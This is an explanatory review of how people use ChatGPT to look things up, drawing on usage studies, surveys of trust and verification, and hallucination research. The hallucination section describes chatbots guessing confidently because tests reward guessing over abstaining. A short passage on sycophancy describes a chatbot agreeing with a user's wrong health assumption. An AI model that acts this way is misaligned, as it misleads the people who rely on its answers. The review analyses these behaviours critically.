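# How people use ChatGPT to look things up: perceptions, trust and common frustrations

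## Looking things up by asking a chatbot

Information seeking means finding, judging and using information to answer a question or meet a need. For most of the 2000s and 2010s, people who did this online relied on web search, typing a few words into a search engine such as Google and choosing among the pages it listed. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many of them have put the same questions to a chatbot, a general-purpose conversational program that runs on a large language model (software that learns from a huge body of text how to produce more text). ChatGPT is the best-known chatbot, and Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude work in much the same way. Researchers have been studying why people switch, when they believe the answers, whether they check them, and what frustrates them.

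Research on information seeking is much older than chatbots. Wilson, in *Models in information behaviour research*, traces it to a 1948 Royal Society conference on scientific information, and for decades it mostly concerned scientists and scholars. Orchard and Lodoen (2026), in *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking*, quote the library researcher Carol Kuhlthau, who defined information seeking as finding meaning in information to learn more about a problem. By that definition, it includes making sense of a page as well as finding it.

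People also seek information outside work, for example when they have a headache at home. Savolainen (1995) named this kind of seeking and gave it a framework in *Everyday life information seeking*, which tried the framework out in interviews with eleven teachers and eleven industrial workers. As Lawal and Bitso (2020) give the definition in *Constructionists’ approaches to information literacy*, it covers information that people use to get their bearings from day to day or to deal with a problem that is not directly part of their job. Savolainen distinguished orienting information, which keeps a person up to date with the world, from practical information, which helps with a particular problem. Savolainen's later review, *Everyday life as an evolving context of information behaviour* (2023), repeats the original warning against falsely separating work from everyday life and gives the example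 of a language course, which may serve both a career and a hobby.

### Eight behaviours and a headache

Breaking a search into parts makes it easier to see what changes when a chatbot replaces a search engine. The best-known breakdown comes from David Ellis, who found six behaviours among academic social scientists in *A Behavioural Approach to Information Retrieval System Design* (1989). For *A Comparison of the Information Seeking Patterns of Researchers* (1993), Ellis, Cox and Hall interviewed physicists in Manchester and chemists in Sheffield and found no fundamental difference between the disciplines. The table applies the eight behaviours in the fuller version of the model to someone who wants to get rid of a headache, an example that Orchard and Lodoen use to compare Google with a chatbot.

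| Behaviour | Meaning | In a web search | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | Beginning to look | The user types "headache remedies" | The user asks how to get rid of a headache |
| Chaining | Following a lead from one item to the next | The user clicks from a general page to one on tension headaches | The user asks a follow-up question, or takes up one that the chatbot offers |
| Browsing | Looking around with a loose aim | The user skims the results and opens a few | The user reads the remedies that the answer happens to include |
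| Differentiating | Filtering by known differences between sources | The user prefers a hospital's page to a pill seller's | The system settles what goes into the answer |
| Monitoring | Keeping up with a source over time | The user returns to a trusted health site | The user reopens the conversation or asks again |
| Extracting | Picking out the relevant material | The user finds the dose halfway down a page | The system writes out the dose |
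| Verifying | Checking accuracy | The user compares the dose with a second site or the packet | The user makes the same check, but has to leave the answer to do it |
| Ending | Tying up loose ends | The user runs a last search on when to see a doctor | The user asks a last question on when to see a doctor |

Ellis called these features rather than stages because their order varies from person to person and from day to day. Wilson accepts this but adds that starting comes first, ending comes last and verifying probably comes just before the end. Wilson also points out that browsing, chaining and monitoring are ways of searching, while differentiating is a filter and extracting is something a person does to a source they already have.

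A search engine filters pages by ranking them, but leaves the user to choose among them and find the answer. A chatbot does most of this differentiating and extracting. The user still does the starting and ending, and chaining takes less effort, since typing "I think I have a tension headache" is enough to get a narrower answer. Verifying is left to the user in both cases, though a web search usually shows a second opinion one line further down the screen. People don't always do the steps the chatbot leaves to them. In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) found that ChatGPT users skipped several of Ellis's steps more often than Google users did.

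### Where the answer comes from

When a chatbot answers without searching the web, its language model generates the reply a small piece of text at a time, computing at each step which pieces are likely to come next given the question and the words so far. The model learns these likelihoods in pretraining, when developers fit it to an enormous collection of text, and in post-training, when they adjust it to give helpful answers. It uses the same process, and the same confident prose, to describe a common painkiller and an obscure side effect.

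Chatbots sometimes present false statements or invented references as fact, which is called hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation starts from an easier task than writing: looking at a finished statement and saying whether it is valid. They prove that a pretrained model's rate of false output must be at least

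err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err_iiv is the model's error rate on that yes-or-no task, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements that look plausible, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. For birthdays the subtracted terms are small, because each correct date has 364 wrong ones beside it. So where a model can't tell true from false, it will write falsehoods, even if every sentence in its training text was correct. Facts without any pattern are the worst. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. By the same reasoning, the ordinary advice about headaches, which thousands of pages repeat, should be much safer than a rare interaction between two drugs.

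Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, so tuning a model for high scores trains it to guess. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises evidence that the people who rate answers during training prefer the ones that agree with them. Their feedback encourages sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy. For example, a chatbot may agree with someone who asks "it's just stress, isn't it?" even if they are wrong.

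ChatGPT can still give wrong answers when it searches the web. It searches automatically for some questions, and users can also choose to search, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*. The system typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries, sends them to a search provider and writes a reply with links to sources. The queries may not capture what the user meant, the page may be out of date, or the reply may misstate a correct page. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* warns that both results and citations can be wrong, and tells users to open the source and check whether it supports the answer. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also covers models that search.

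### Trust, reliance and checking

Trust is a person's belief that an answer or a tool can be depended on, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. Reliance is acting on an answer. The two can easily differ. For example, someone may say in a survey that chatbots are no good for medical questions, then later that day take a tablet that ChatGPT suggested.

Neither high trust nor high reliance is good or bad in itself, because that depends on the answer. Appropriate reliance means relying on answers that are right and not on answers that are wrong. Suppose the person with the headache asks whether a cold remedy is safe to take on top of a full dose of paracetamol:

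| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The user relies on it** | Appropriate reliance: the user learns that the remedy also contains paracetamol, and leaves it out | Over-reliance: the user reads that the two are safe together, and takes a double dose |
| **The user does not rely on it** | Under-reliance: the user dismisses a correct warning, and takes both | Appropriate reliance: the user doubts the reassurance, and leaves the remedy out |

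The obvious way for a user to get from the wrong cells to the right ones is to verify the answer, which means checking it against another source or what they already know. Reading the packet would work here. Intending to check is not enough, and Mittal and colleagues sensibly counted stated intentions to verify separately from actual checks.

A single percentage for appropriate reliance can mislead. If a chatbot is right 95 times in 100, a user who believes every answer scores 95% without using any judgement. Researchers therefore need to look at the wrong answers separately, but outside an experiment they rarely know which answers were wrong.

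### What each kind of study can show

Usage records are the best evidence of what people do at scale because they don't rely on memory, but they are poor evidence of whether people found what they needed. In *The New Shape of Search*, Iannelli and Ai (2026), who work for a commercial firm, analysed browsing data from February 2026 for people in the United States and Britain who had agreed to let software record it. For the average user, 34% of sessions with a chatbot included no search and no visit to any other website. Iannelli and Ai decline to conclude that the chatbot had settled the question in those sessions, since a timestamp can't distinguish a satisfied user from one who gave up or asked someone offline. Their data also leave out the text of the conversations and anything done in a phone app.

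Surveys can estimate how common a habit or belief is if the respondents resemble the population. But the results depend on people's memory and on how the questions are worded. Someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes may interpret "Do you trust ChatGPT?" differently from someone who asks it about a lump on their body. People who say they check answers "often" may be reporting what they intend to do rather than what they actually do.

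Interviews reveal people's reasons. Most in this field are semi-structured, meaning the interviewer prepares questions but can also follow up, and so can discover answers that no survey designer thought to list. Ten to thirty interviewees are often enough to do this. If one user in ten has a certain reason for preferring a chatbot, twenty randomly chosen interviewees will include at least one such person 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰).

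We can learn very little from the same twenty people about how common the reason is. If four of them mention it, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. If 200 of 1,000 survey respondents mentioned it, the range would be roughly 18% to 23%. The range for the interviews also understates the uncertainty, because it assumes a random sample, and interviewees are more often students or volunteers who answered an advertisement. Some interviewees may also value speed but not think to mention it.

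Observation catches what people forget or wouldn't admit. In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking while they carry out a task. *How does AI chat change search behaviors?* (Capra and Arguello, 2023) observed ten people from one university who had a chat window and a search engine side by side. Some started with the chat, while others ignored it. One author did the analysis in less than a week, and the paper says it may have missed themes. The tasks were also assigned, so participants weren't looking up answers they needed in their own lives. A diary study, in which people record their own activity over days or weeks, is closer to ordinary life but takes a lot of effort from participants.

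Only experiments can show that the tool caused a difference. In daily life, people bring different questions to ChatGPT and Google, but if researchers assign people to one or the other at random, the two groups should differ only in the tool they use. The comparison becomes less reliable when participants drop out, because those who stay may be unusual, perhaps in different ways in each group. Mittal and colleagues combined an experiment with an eight-day diary and put 40 people in each group; 14 finished with ChatGPT and 21 with Google.

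### A product that keeps changing

Another difficulty with all of these studies is that ChatGPT has changed over time. When it launched in November 2022, it had no web access and answered only from its training. When Capra and Arguello collected their data in March 2023, Microsoft and Google had opened their own search chatbots only to limited groups, and the GPT-3.5 model in the study gave no links to sources. OpenAI introduced web browsing for paying subscribers during 2023, added spoken conversation that September, and in 2024 added a memory that carries details from one conversation to the next.

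In May 2024 Google began showing users in the United States AI Overviews, which are generated answers that appear above the list of results. ChatGPT search followed on 31 October 2024, at first only for subscribers and people on a waiting list. According to Fortune (2024), some earlier ChatGPT answers had included citations, but the new version displayed its sources more prominently. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* describes a button that opens a sidebar of references. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Search*, a later help page, lists the feature as available to everyone, including people who have not logged in.

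A complaint from early 2023 that ChatGPT never gives its sources was therefore fair then but is little evidence about the product of 2026. With memory, two people who type the same question about headaches may get different answers, and with voice, some users hear an answer without looking at any links. Google searches can now show AI summaries too, which makes ChatGPT harder to compare with "ordinary" search. Mittal and colleagues had to ask their Google group to add "-ai" to every query to hide these summaries, and they checked screenshots to make sure that people had done it.

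## What people ask ChatGPT, from usage records

Much of what researchers know about the questions people ask ChatGPT comes from OpenAI. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and examined one message from each. Six of the seven authors worked at OpenAI, and the seventh was the Harvard economist David Deming. They found that "seeking information" grew from 14% of messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later. Whether this means people were looking more things up depends on what the category includes.

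No researcher read the messages. Software first removed names and other personal details, and then a small language model, GPT-5-mini, labelled each message according to written definitions. The model also received up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, because a request such as "10 more" is unclear without them. To check the labels, the researchers compared the model's with human ones on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with a different chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models. The labels largely agreed, but WildChat's users had chosen to share their conversations and may ask different things from ordinary ChatGPT users.

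During the study, ChatGPT grew from 451 million messages a day in June 2024 to 2.6 billion a year later. We can roughly estimate the number of messages of each type by multiplying its share by these totals. Messages seeking information rose from about 63 million a day to about 630 million. Requests for writing fell from 36% of messages to 24%, but their number nearly quadrupled by the same estimate.

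### Marathon times and workout plans

The model chose among 24 narrow categories, which the researchers then grouped into seven topics. These are the five largest:

| Topic | What it includes | Example | July 2024 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | How-to advice, tutoring, new ideas, health and self-care | A workout plan for one particular runner | 29% | 29% |
| Seeking information | Specific facts, products to buy, recipes | Qualifying times for the Boston Marathon | 14% | 24% |
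| Writing | Editing, drafting, translating, summarising, fiction | A more formal version of an email | 36% | 24% |
| Multimedia | Making, finding or analysing images and other media | A picture for a birthday card | 2% | 7% |
| Technical help | Programming, calculation, data analysis | A fix for a broken program | 12% | 5% |

Chatterji and colleagues separate the first two topics by whether the answer should be the same for everyone. The marathon's qualifying times don't depend on who asks, but a good workout plan depends on the runner's fitness and goals, and the runner can then ask for changes. The researchers consider seeking information a very close substitute for web search.

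But people have always used search engines for guidance too. Someone who asks how to get rid of a headache is seeking information in the ordinary sense, but OpenAI's categories most likely put the question under health and self-care, which is part of practical guidance. In the same category, a question about getting red wine out of a carpet would be how-to advice, and one about why bread rises would probably be tutoring. Most of what Savolainen calls "practical information", the kind that helps with a particular problem in daily life, would therefore count as guidance.

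*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students' prompts, defines information seeking differently. It counts messages in which the student wants to understand something rather than have ChatGPT produce something, such as "what is a multiplexer" or a request to explain TikTok to someone who doesn't know it. By this definition, information seeking was the most common category in the study.

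In OpenAI's figures, tutoring made up 36% of practical guidance over the whole period, and how-to advice another 30%. If those proportions held in mid-2025, adding both to "seeking information" would raise it from 24% of messages to about 43%. Adding health questions would raise it further. Some tutoring is practice rather than explanation, so 43% is a rough estimate, but it is probably closer than 24% to what most people mean by looking things up.

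### Asking, doing and expressing

Chatterji and colleagues also labelled each message by what the user wanted from it. Asking means seeking information or advice to be better informed or make a better decision. Doing means wanting ChatGPT to produce something, such as an email, a table or a piece of code. Expressing covers all other messages, such as a greeting or a remark about the user's day.

Messages on the same topic can fall on different sides of this division. In one of the paper's examples, a request for advice on recovering from a sports injury counts as asking, while a request for a recovery plan to print out counts as doing, though both are practical guidance. Asking is therefore much broader than "seeking information". It includes "Who was president after Lincoln?" as well as questions about the difference between correlation and causation and what to look for in a health plan.

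In July 2024 asking and doing each made up about 46% of messages, and expressing just under 8%. By late June 2025 asking had risen to 51.6% and expressing to 13.8%, while doing had fallen to 34.6%. Asking gained about six percentage points while "seeking information" gained ten, so some of the growth in factual questions must have replaced other kinds of asking. Technical help was probably one of these, since its share fell by more than half and its messages were as often asking as doing.

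The rise in factual questions also coincided with the arrival of ChatGPT search in October 2024. Better access to current facts would give people a reason to ask for more of them, but the study doesn't test this. The researchers attribute the overall growth in use to better models and to people slowly finding new uses for what the models could already do.

### The figures for 2026

OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular publication called Signals. The 26 October 2026 edition, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on the plans individuals usually hold. Practical guidance, writing and information seeking are still the top three topics. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August, reports that all three remained ahead of multimedia, which was growing fastest and had reached 7.8% of messages.

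OpenAI changed how it draws the sample for Signals, so the Signals figures do not directly continue the series that rose from 14% to 24%. The 2025 study picked conversations at random and took one message from each, so a conversation with a single question counted as much as an hour-long editing session. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* explains that Signals instead picks messages at random, which changes the reported shares somewhat.

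If one person asks how long to boil an egg in one message and another sends nine messages about a cover letter, information seeking accounts for half of the conversations but only a tenth of the messages. If people usually look up facts in short conversations, Signals will show a lower share of information seeking than the 2025 study did, even if nobody's habits have changed. It will also show a smaller rise if most of the new lookups were short.

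The classifier is a less likely cause of any gap, because OpenAI used the same categories and the same GPT-5-mini model in the study and in the edition of Signals that ran to December 2025. Chance is also unlikely. Signals uses 100,000 messages a month, according to OpenAI's *Data Dictionary*, and with a sample that size the margin of error on a share of 20% is about a quarter of a percentage point. OpenAI adds some random noise to protect privacy, and figures for small groups, such as one topic in one American state, vary more.

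People's habits may also have changed. Shares add up to 100%, so when multimedia's share grew after OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026, the share of at least one other category had to fall. The way to look for such changes is to compare one month of Signals with another, without using the 24% figure.

The main figure behind the title *From asking to doing* compares use at work with use outside it, though the title suggests that people are moving away from questions. People were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it, where "asking" was still the largest category. Most use of individual accounts is outside work. Chatterji and colleagues put the share at 73% of messages in June 2025, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the balance continued in line with past trends.

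### A check from outside the company

Outsiders can't reanalyse OpenAI's messages, but they can ask users to share their own chat histories. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which has the same title as OpenAI's study, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. Using OpenAI's published definitions, they classified 28.8% of the conversations as practical guidance, 22.0% as seeking information and 21.5% as writing.

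These shares are close to OpenAI's, which is some evidence that the company's sampling did not distort its results. The match is weaker evidence that the labels are right, because Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also used GPT-5-mini to assign them. Their participants were also unusual, since they did small paid jobs online, many were students, and two thirds were men.

The researchers then used a program to group similar conversations without OpenAI's categories, and found subjects that the broad labels don't show. Health and wellness was the largest group in India (8.0% of conversations) and Brazil (9.2%). In Pakistan the largest was translation between Urdu and English, and in Nigeria current affairs came second. The "practical guidance" category covers questions about both symptoms and religious practice, though a wrong answer could have very different consequences in each case.

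Their results on asking differ from OpenAI's. Between each person's first three active months and their last three, asking fell by 10.6 percentage points and expressing rose by 13.7. But one of the researchers also labelled 194 conversations by hand, and agreed with only 35% of the labelling model's "expressing" labels. Most of the others were asking or doing. One user listed their symptoms and then asked what a newly prescribed medicine does, which is plainly information seeking, but with background that people rarely type into Google. If users have learned to give ChatGPT more of this background, the labelling model may increasingly mistake their questions for self-expression, and asking would have fallen by less than the study measured.

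### Needs that are more than questions

People often want several things at once, which is a problem for any method that labels one message at a time. In *Information Needs and Practices Supported by ChatGPT*, Gorichanaz (2025) instead analysed 205 users' whole accounts of what they did with ChatGPT, mostly from Reddit, and sorted them into six practices: writing, deciding, identifying, ideating (coming up with ideas), talking and critiquing.

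A person with a bad headache could use ChatGPT in all six ways in one evening. They might ask what kind of headache it is (identifying), whether to see a doctor (deciding) and for ways to spend less time at a screen (ideating). They might then ask ChatGPT to find flaws in their plan (critiquing), write a message to their manager (writing) and keep them company while they worry (talking). OpenAI's method would classify these requests under several topics, and as asking, doing or expressing.

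Gorichanaz argues that an information need is a need to cope skilfully with the world, which takes both understanding and action, and not just a need to answer a question or make sense of something. This explains well why someone would look up a fact and write an email in the same chat window. But the definition is too broad for measuring how much ChatGPT use is information seeking. If drafting an email to a manager meets an information need, so does almost everything else people do with ChatGPT, and the share of information seeking approaches 100%.

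The 205 accounts can't show how common each practice is. People who write about ChatGPT on Reddit are likely to be enthusiasts, and they have little reason to post about routine lookups, such as how long to boil an egg. Choi, Zhang and Stvilia (2023), in *Exploring Applications and User Experience with Generative AI Tools*, collected posts from Reddit's ChatGPT forum and listed the forum's tech-savvy users as a limitation of their study.

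A 2025 ranking by Zao-Sanders, which drew on Reddit, Quora and online articles, put therapy and companionship first among the uses of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues criticise this ranking, and found that only 1.9% of messages in their own sample concerned relationships and personal reflection. Some of the gap may arise because people write about the uses that mattered most to them, which may not be their most frequent ones.

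### What the records leave out

None of these labels records whether an answer was right, whether the user believed it or whether they acted on it. Chatterji and colleagues come closest, using a classifier to look for satisfaction or annoyance in the user's next message. Good reactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025, and the ratio was higher for asking than for doing. But a user may well reply "thanks" to an invented birthday they believe, or may spot the mistake and close the window without replying.

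The 2025 study also excludes business and university accounts, people who said they were under 18, people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, and deleted conversations. If someone deletes a chat about an embarrassing symptom, for example, that chat isn't counted. The study also leaves out people who used ChatGPT without logging in, which has been possible since April 2024 and may be especially common among people who want one quick fact. It doesn't cover other chatbots or Google's AI summaries, so estimating what share of adults use chatbots to search requires a survey.

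OpenAI also has an interest in the results. Its announcement, *How people are using ChatGPT*, stressed the economic value the study found, and OpenAI (2026) presented Signals as a reference point for policymakers and public debate. The company has published most of its definitions, which let Roy Chowdhury and Garimella apply them to other people's conversations. But it has not published the instructions for the satisfaction classifier, so nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement that reflects most directly on the quality of its product.

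## Surveys of use and trust

Surveys also include people who don't use chatbots, so researchers can ask them why. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 on behalf of the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation. The center recruits its panel by writing to randomly chosen addresses, so people can't volunteer themselves. But most of the people it approaches decline or later drop out, and only about 3% answered this survey. The researchers adjust the results for age, education, internet use and several other traits, but can't adjust for traits they don't measure, such as a liking for new gadgets.

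### Half of American adults

In this survey, 49% of adults said they use chatbots and 44% said they use ChatGPT. Gemini came next at 24%. About a quarter of adults use a chatbot every day. Use falls with age, from 66% of adults under 30 to 23% of those 65 and over.

Searching for information was the most common use. The table gives some of the uses twice, because the two percentages are easy to confuse.

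| Use | Share of all adults | Share of chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 42% | 86% |
| Fun or entertainment | 25% | 51% |
| Medical advice | 20% | 42% |
| Diet and fitness information | 20% | 40% |
| News | 13% | 27% |
| Emotional support or advice | 10% | 20% |

ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) gave the 42% as the share of chatbot users who search for information with them. This would mean that most users don't, but nearly all of them do. The 86% is much higher than the 24% of messages that OpenAI labelled "seeking information", but the two figures are compatible because the first is a share of people, not messages. Someone who looks up one fact a month and drafts emails all day is included in the 86%, even though almost none of their messages are in the 24%.

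More adults read AI summaries than use chatbots. Sixty percent said they read the summaries, 30% said they don't, and 10% weren't sure, while 49% use chatbots. At least 11% of adults must therefore read AI summaries without using a chatbot, so some "non-users" in these surveys may still read AI answers.

Chatbot use has clearly grown, but changes to the survey make it hard to say by how much. In August 2024, 33% of adults said they had used a chatbot. The question changed from "Have you ever used" one in 2024 to "Do you ever use" one in 2026. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up would say yes to the old question but probably no to the new one, which would make the growth look smaller than it was. The earlier survey also counted people who had heard nothing about chatbots as non-users without asking them, while in 2026 everyone was asked. That could make the growth look larger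 if some of those people had used a chatbot without knowing the word. Neither change seems likely to explain a rise of 16 percentage points.

Gottfried and colleagues gave the non-users five possible reasons for not using chatbots and asked how much each one mattered:

| Reason | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about use of personal information | 54% | 24% |
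| Don't trust chatbots to give accurate information | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Others would judge them | 3% | 11% |

Three quarters of non-users, or about 38% of all adults, gave doubts about accuracy as at least a minor reason for not using chatbots. This may overstate how many people those doubts keep away, because people easily agree with a sensible reason on a list, and someone who has no use for a chatbot may well also think it inaccurate. More non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason than doubts about accuracy, and 67% of non-users thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next year.

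Users are more positive, with 58% saying chatbots make them better informed and 10% saying chatbots make them less informed. But people who believe a wrong answer will also feel better informed.

### Six countries in 2025

The best source for comparing countries is the *Generative AI and news report 2025* from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. For the report, the polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States in June and July 2025. On average across the six countries, 24% had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 11% a year earlier. This was the most common use, ahead of creating text, images and other media (21%).

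Some of this rise may come from a change in the questionnaire. The 24% appears to count everyone who picked at least one information task from a list, and in 2025 the list had a new option, "researching a topic", which 15% of people picked. People who were doing only that in 2024 had no option to pick. The institute asked about factual questions and advice in both years, and each rose from 6% to 11%, so it seems safer to say that information seeking nearly doubled than that it more than doubled.

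The survey also asked about trust in particular tools, and 29% of people said they trust ChatGPT, compared with 18% for Gemini and 12% each for Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI. Trust in ChatGPT exceeded distrust by 12 percentage points, so about 17% distrusted it. The remaining respondents, more than half, had no view either way or had never heard of it. Awareness of ChatGPT ranged from 68% in Argentina to 79% in Denmark, so roughly four in ten of the people who had heard of it trusted it. The United Kingdom was the only one of the six countries where more people distrusted ChatGPT than trusted it.

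AI summaries did better, though a different group of people rated them. In the past week, 54% of respondents had seen an AI-generated answer to a search, and half of those who had said they trust such answers. Many gave speed as a reason, and others said AI draws on a vast amount of material. One person trusted the answers because they were "usually close to what I'm looking for". People also said their trust depended on the subject, and that they would check answers about health or politics elsewhere.

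The Reuters Institute found that 46% of people who trust AI summaries say they always or often click through to the sources, compared with 20% of those who distrust them, although distrust would seem to give people more reason to check. The institute suggests that people may click to read more rather than to check, or that people who click come to trust the summaries because the sources match. People who distrust the summaries may also scroll past them to the ordinary results without clicking on the links inside.

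People volunteer for YouGov's panel, and the company fills quotas for age, gender, region and political leaning. The sample therefore resembles each country's population on those four traits, but people who join online panels are more often well educated and politically active. The institute treats differences of two percentage points or less as meaningless.

### News, and how often people click

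Trust is lower when people are asked about news. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report, uses online surveys from January and February 2026. Across 48 markets, 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% call them their main source. Only 20% of people trust news from chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time.

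Among chatbot users, however, trust was 44%, compared with 17% among non-users. The chapter doesn't specify whether "users" means people who use chatbots for news or for anything at all, but only the first meaning fits the reported overall figure of about 20%. If users are the 10% who get news from chatbots, the average is 0.10 × 44 + 0.90 × 17, or about 20%. If they were a third of the population, roughly the share using any generative AI weekly in the six countries in 2025, the average would be about 26%. The low overall figure is therefore mostly the opinion of people who don't get news from chatbots.

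Press accounts of the same report give different figures for how often people click through to the original articles. The summary of The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* says 44% of active users trust AI-generated news but "only 4 percent regularly click through". Tobitt (2026), in *Publishing trends for 2026*, says 42% of people who use chatbots for news always or often click through.

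The 4% and Tobitt's 42% are both right, but they are shares of different groups. According to the chapter, the 4% is a share of all respondents in 27 markets, including those who never use chatbots for news, while Tobitt's 42% is a share of those who do. Only 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news, and 4 divided by 9 is 44%, which matches Tobitt's figure allowing for rounding. The South Korean figures also match: 8% of all respondents there regularly click through and 14% use chatbots for news, which gives 57%, and Tobitt reports 56%. The Decoder's article gives the correct base further down, but its summary reads as if 96% of users rarely click.

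Among all respondents, 19% said they regularly click through from search engines and 17% from social media. These figures don't show that a person is less likely to click through when using a chatbot, because many more people use search and social media for news than use chatbots. A fair comparison would divide each figure by the number of people who use search or social media for news, but the chapter doesn't give those numbers.

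All of these figures are self-reported, and the Reuters Institute warns that they may be too high or too low.

Wanting more detail was the most common reason for clicking through from chatbots, search and social media, but fewer of those who clicked from chatbots gave this reason (51%) than of those who clicked from search (59%) or social media (60%). Chatbot users were more likely to say they wanted to verify the news (44%) or find out about the source (43%). A third of people who use chatbots for news also ask the chatbot to judge how reliable a source is, a form of verification that depends on the chatbot's own accuracy.

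### Health questions

People have more to lose from a wrong answer about health. KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, surveyed 2,480 adults in May 2026. It found that 29% use AI tools or chatbots for health information at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024.

Other surveys from the same few months give quite different impressions of how common this is:

| Survey | What people reported | Share of US adults |
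|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | Using a chatbot for medical advice | 20% |
| KFF, February to March | Using AI for physical or mental health information in the past year | 32% |
| KFF, May | Using AI for health information at least monthly | 29% |
| KFF, May | Using AI for health information at least occasionally | About 60% |

The figure for February to March comes from SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*, a summary by the company that ran the survey. Habits can't have changed this much in three months, and the 60% is higher than the 49% of adults who said in February that they use chatbots at all. The most likely explanation is that KFF asked about "AI tools or chatbots" and some people included the AI summaries they see on Google. "Health information" is also broader than "medical advice" and could include how much protein is in an egg. "Occasionally"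 has no time limit, so people can choose it if they remember doing something once. The monthly figure is more useful because it at least refers to a definite habit.

KFF also found that 56% of adults were confident they could tell whether health information from AI was true, but only 14% were very confident. ABC News described the 56% as a share of users, but it is a share of all adults. Among people who use AI for health information at least monthly, 69% were confident, compared with 51% of everyone else.

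In KFF's June 2024 poll, 56% of adults were *not* confident. That question, as KFF describes it, was about information from chatbots in general, while the 2026 question was about health information. Some of the apparent reversal in public opinion could therefore come from the wording.

KFF also measured people's confidence without testing whether they could tell true answers from false ones. Heavy users may be more confident because practice has made them better at this, or because they have never noticed a mistake. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, so it is unclear whether the 69% is good or bad news.

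KFF suggests that confidence may be why few users of social media and AI check what they read, but its evidence on checking in that poll covers only social media. In the earlier poll, about 42% of people who had used AI for advice on physical health never followed up with a health professional, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*. Some of them may have checked in another way, and others may not have needed to, for example if they had only asked how to stretch a stiff calf.

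### Twelve people who checked

A smaller survey did ask about checking chatbot answers. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people in several countries in May 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 63 had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Yun and Bickmore asked respondents whether they had cross-checked the information from each source they had used, and whether they had followed its advice.

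| Source | People who used it | Cross-checked | Followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 291 | 144 (49%) | 184 (63%) |
| Health websites | 203 | 63 (31%) | 132 (65%) |
| Social media | 119 | 43 (36%) | 59 (50%) |
| Chatbots | 63 | 12 (19%) | 30 (48%) |

Yun and Bickmore describe the chatbot users as more cautious, which fits their following advice less often but not their checking it less often. Of the 63 chatbot users, 30 followed the advice and 12 said they had cross-checked it. So at least 18 (29%) followed advice that, by their own account, they hadn't cross-checked.

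Factors other than carelessness could explain the low rate of checking. A person who ignores an answer has no reason to check it. The questions also differed, with 27% of chatbot users having asked about medication, compared with 51% of search engine users. Finally, checking is easier in a web search.

The sample is also small, at 63 users. If it were random, the true rate of checking could plausibly be from 11% to 30%, and the true rate of following advice from 36% to 60%. The rate of checking does seem lower for chatbots than for search engines, but the study can't show that people follow advice from chatbots less often than advice from social media.

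People who used chatbots rated the trustworthiness of the information at a median of 4 out of 5, and users of every other source, including social media, gave the same median rating. Their reported behaviour, however, varied a lot.

The survey also found that people with a more favourable attitude to AI checked slightly less and followed advice slightly more. Both correlations were only 0.13 in size, on a scale from 0 to 1, and they cover all of a person's sources, not just chatbots. The paper tests 40 such correlations, and about two would pass the usual threshold by chance. I would want to see this result repeated before relying on it.

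### Putting up with mistakes

People may say they trust ChatGPT because they think it is accurate or because they enjoy using it. In *Personality over Precision*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025) tried to separate these reasons by asking 173 Americans on Prolific whether they would accept some mistakes in return for a tool they liked better. Of these respondents, 113 used both Google and ChatGPT every day, and the other 60 used Google every day but ChatGPT only weekly or monthly.

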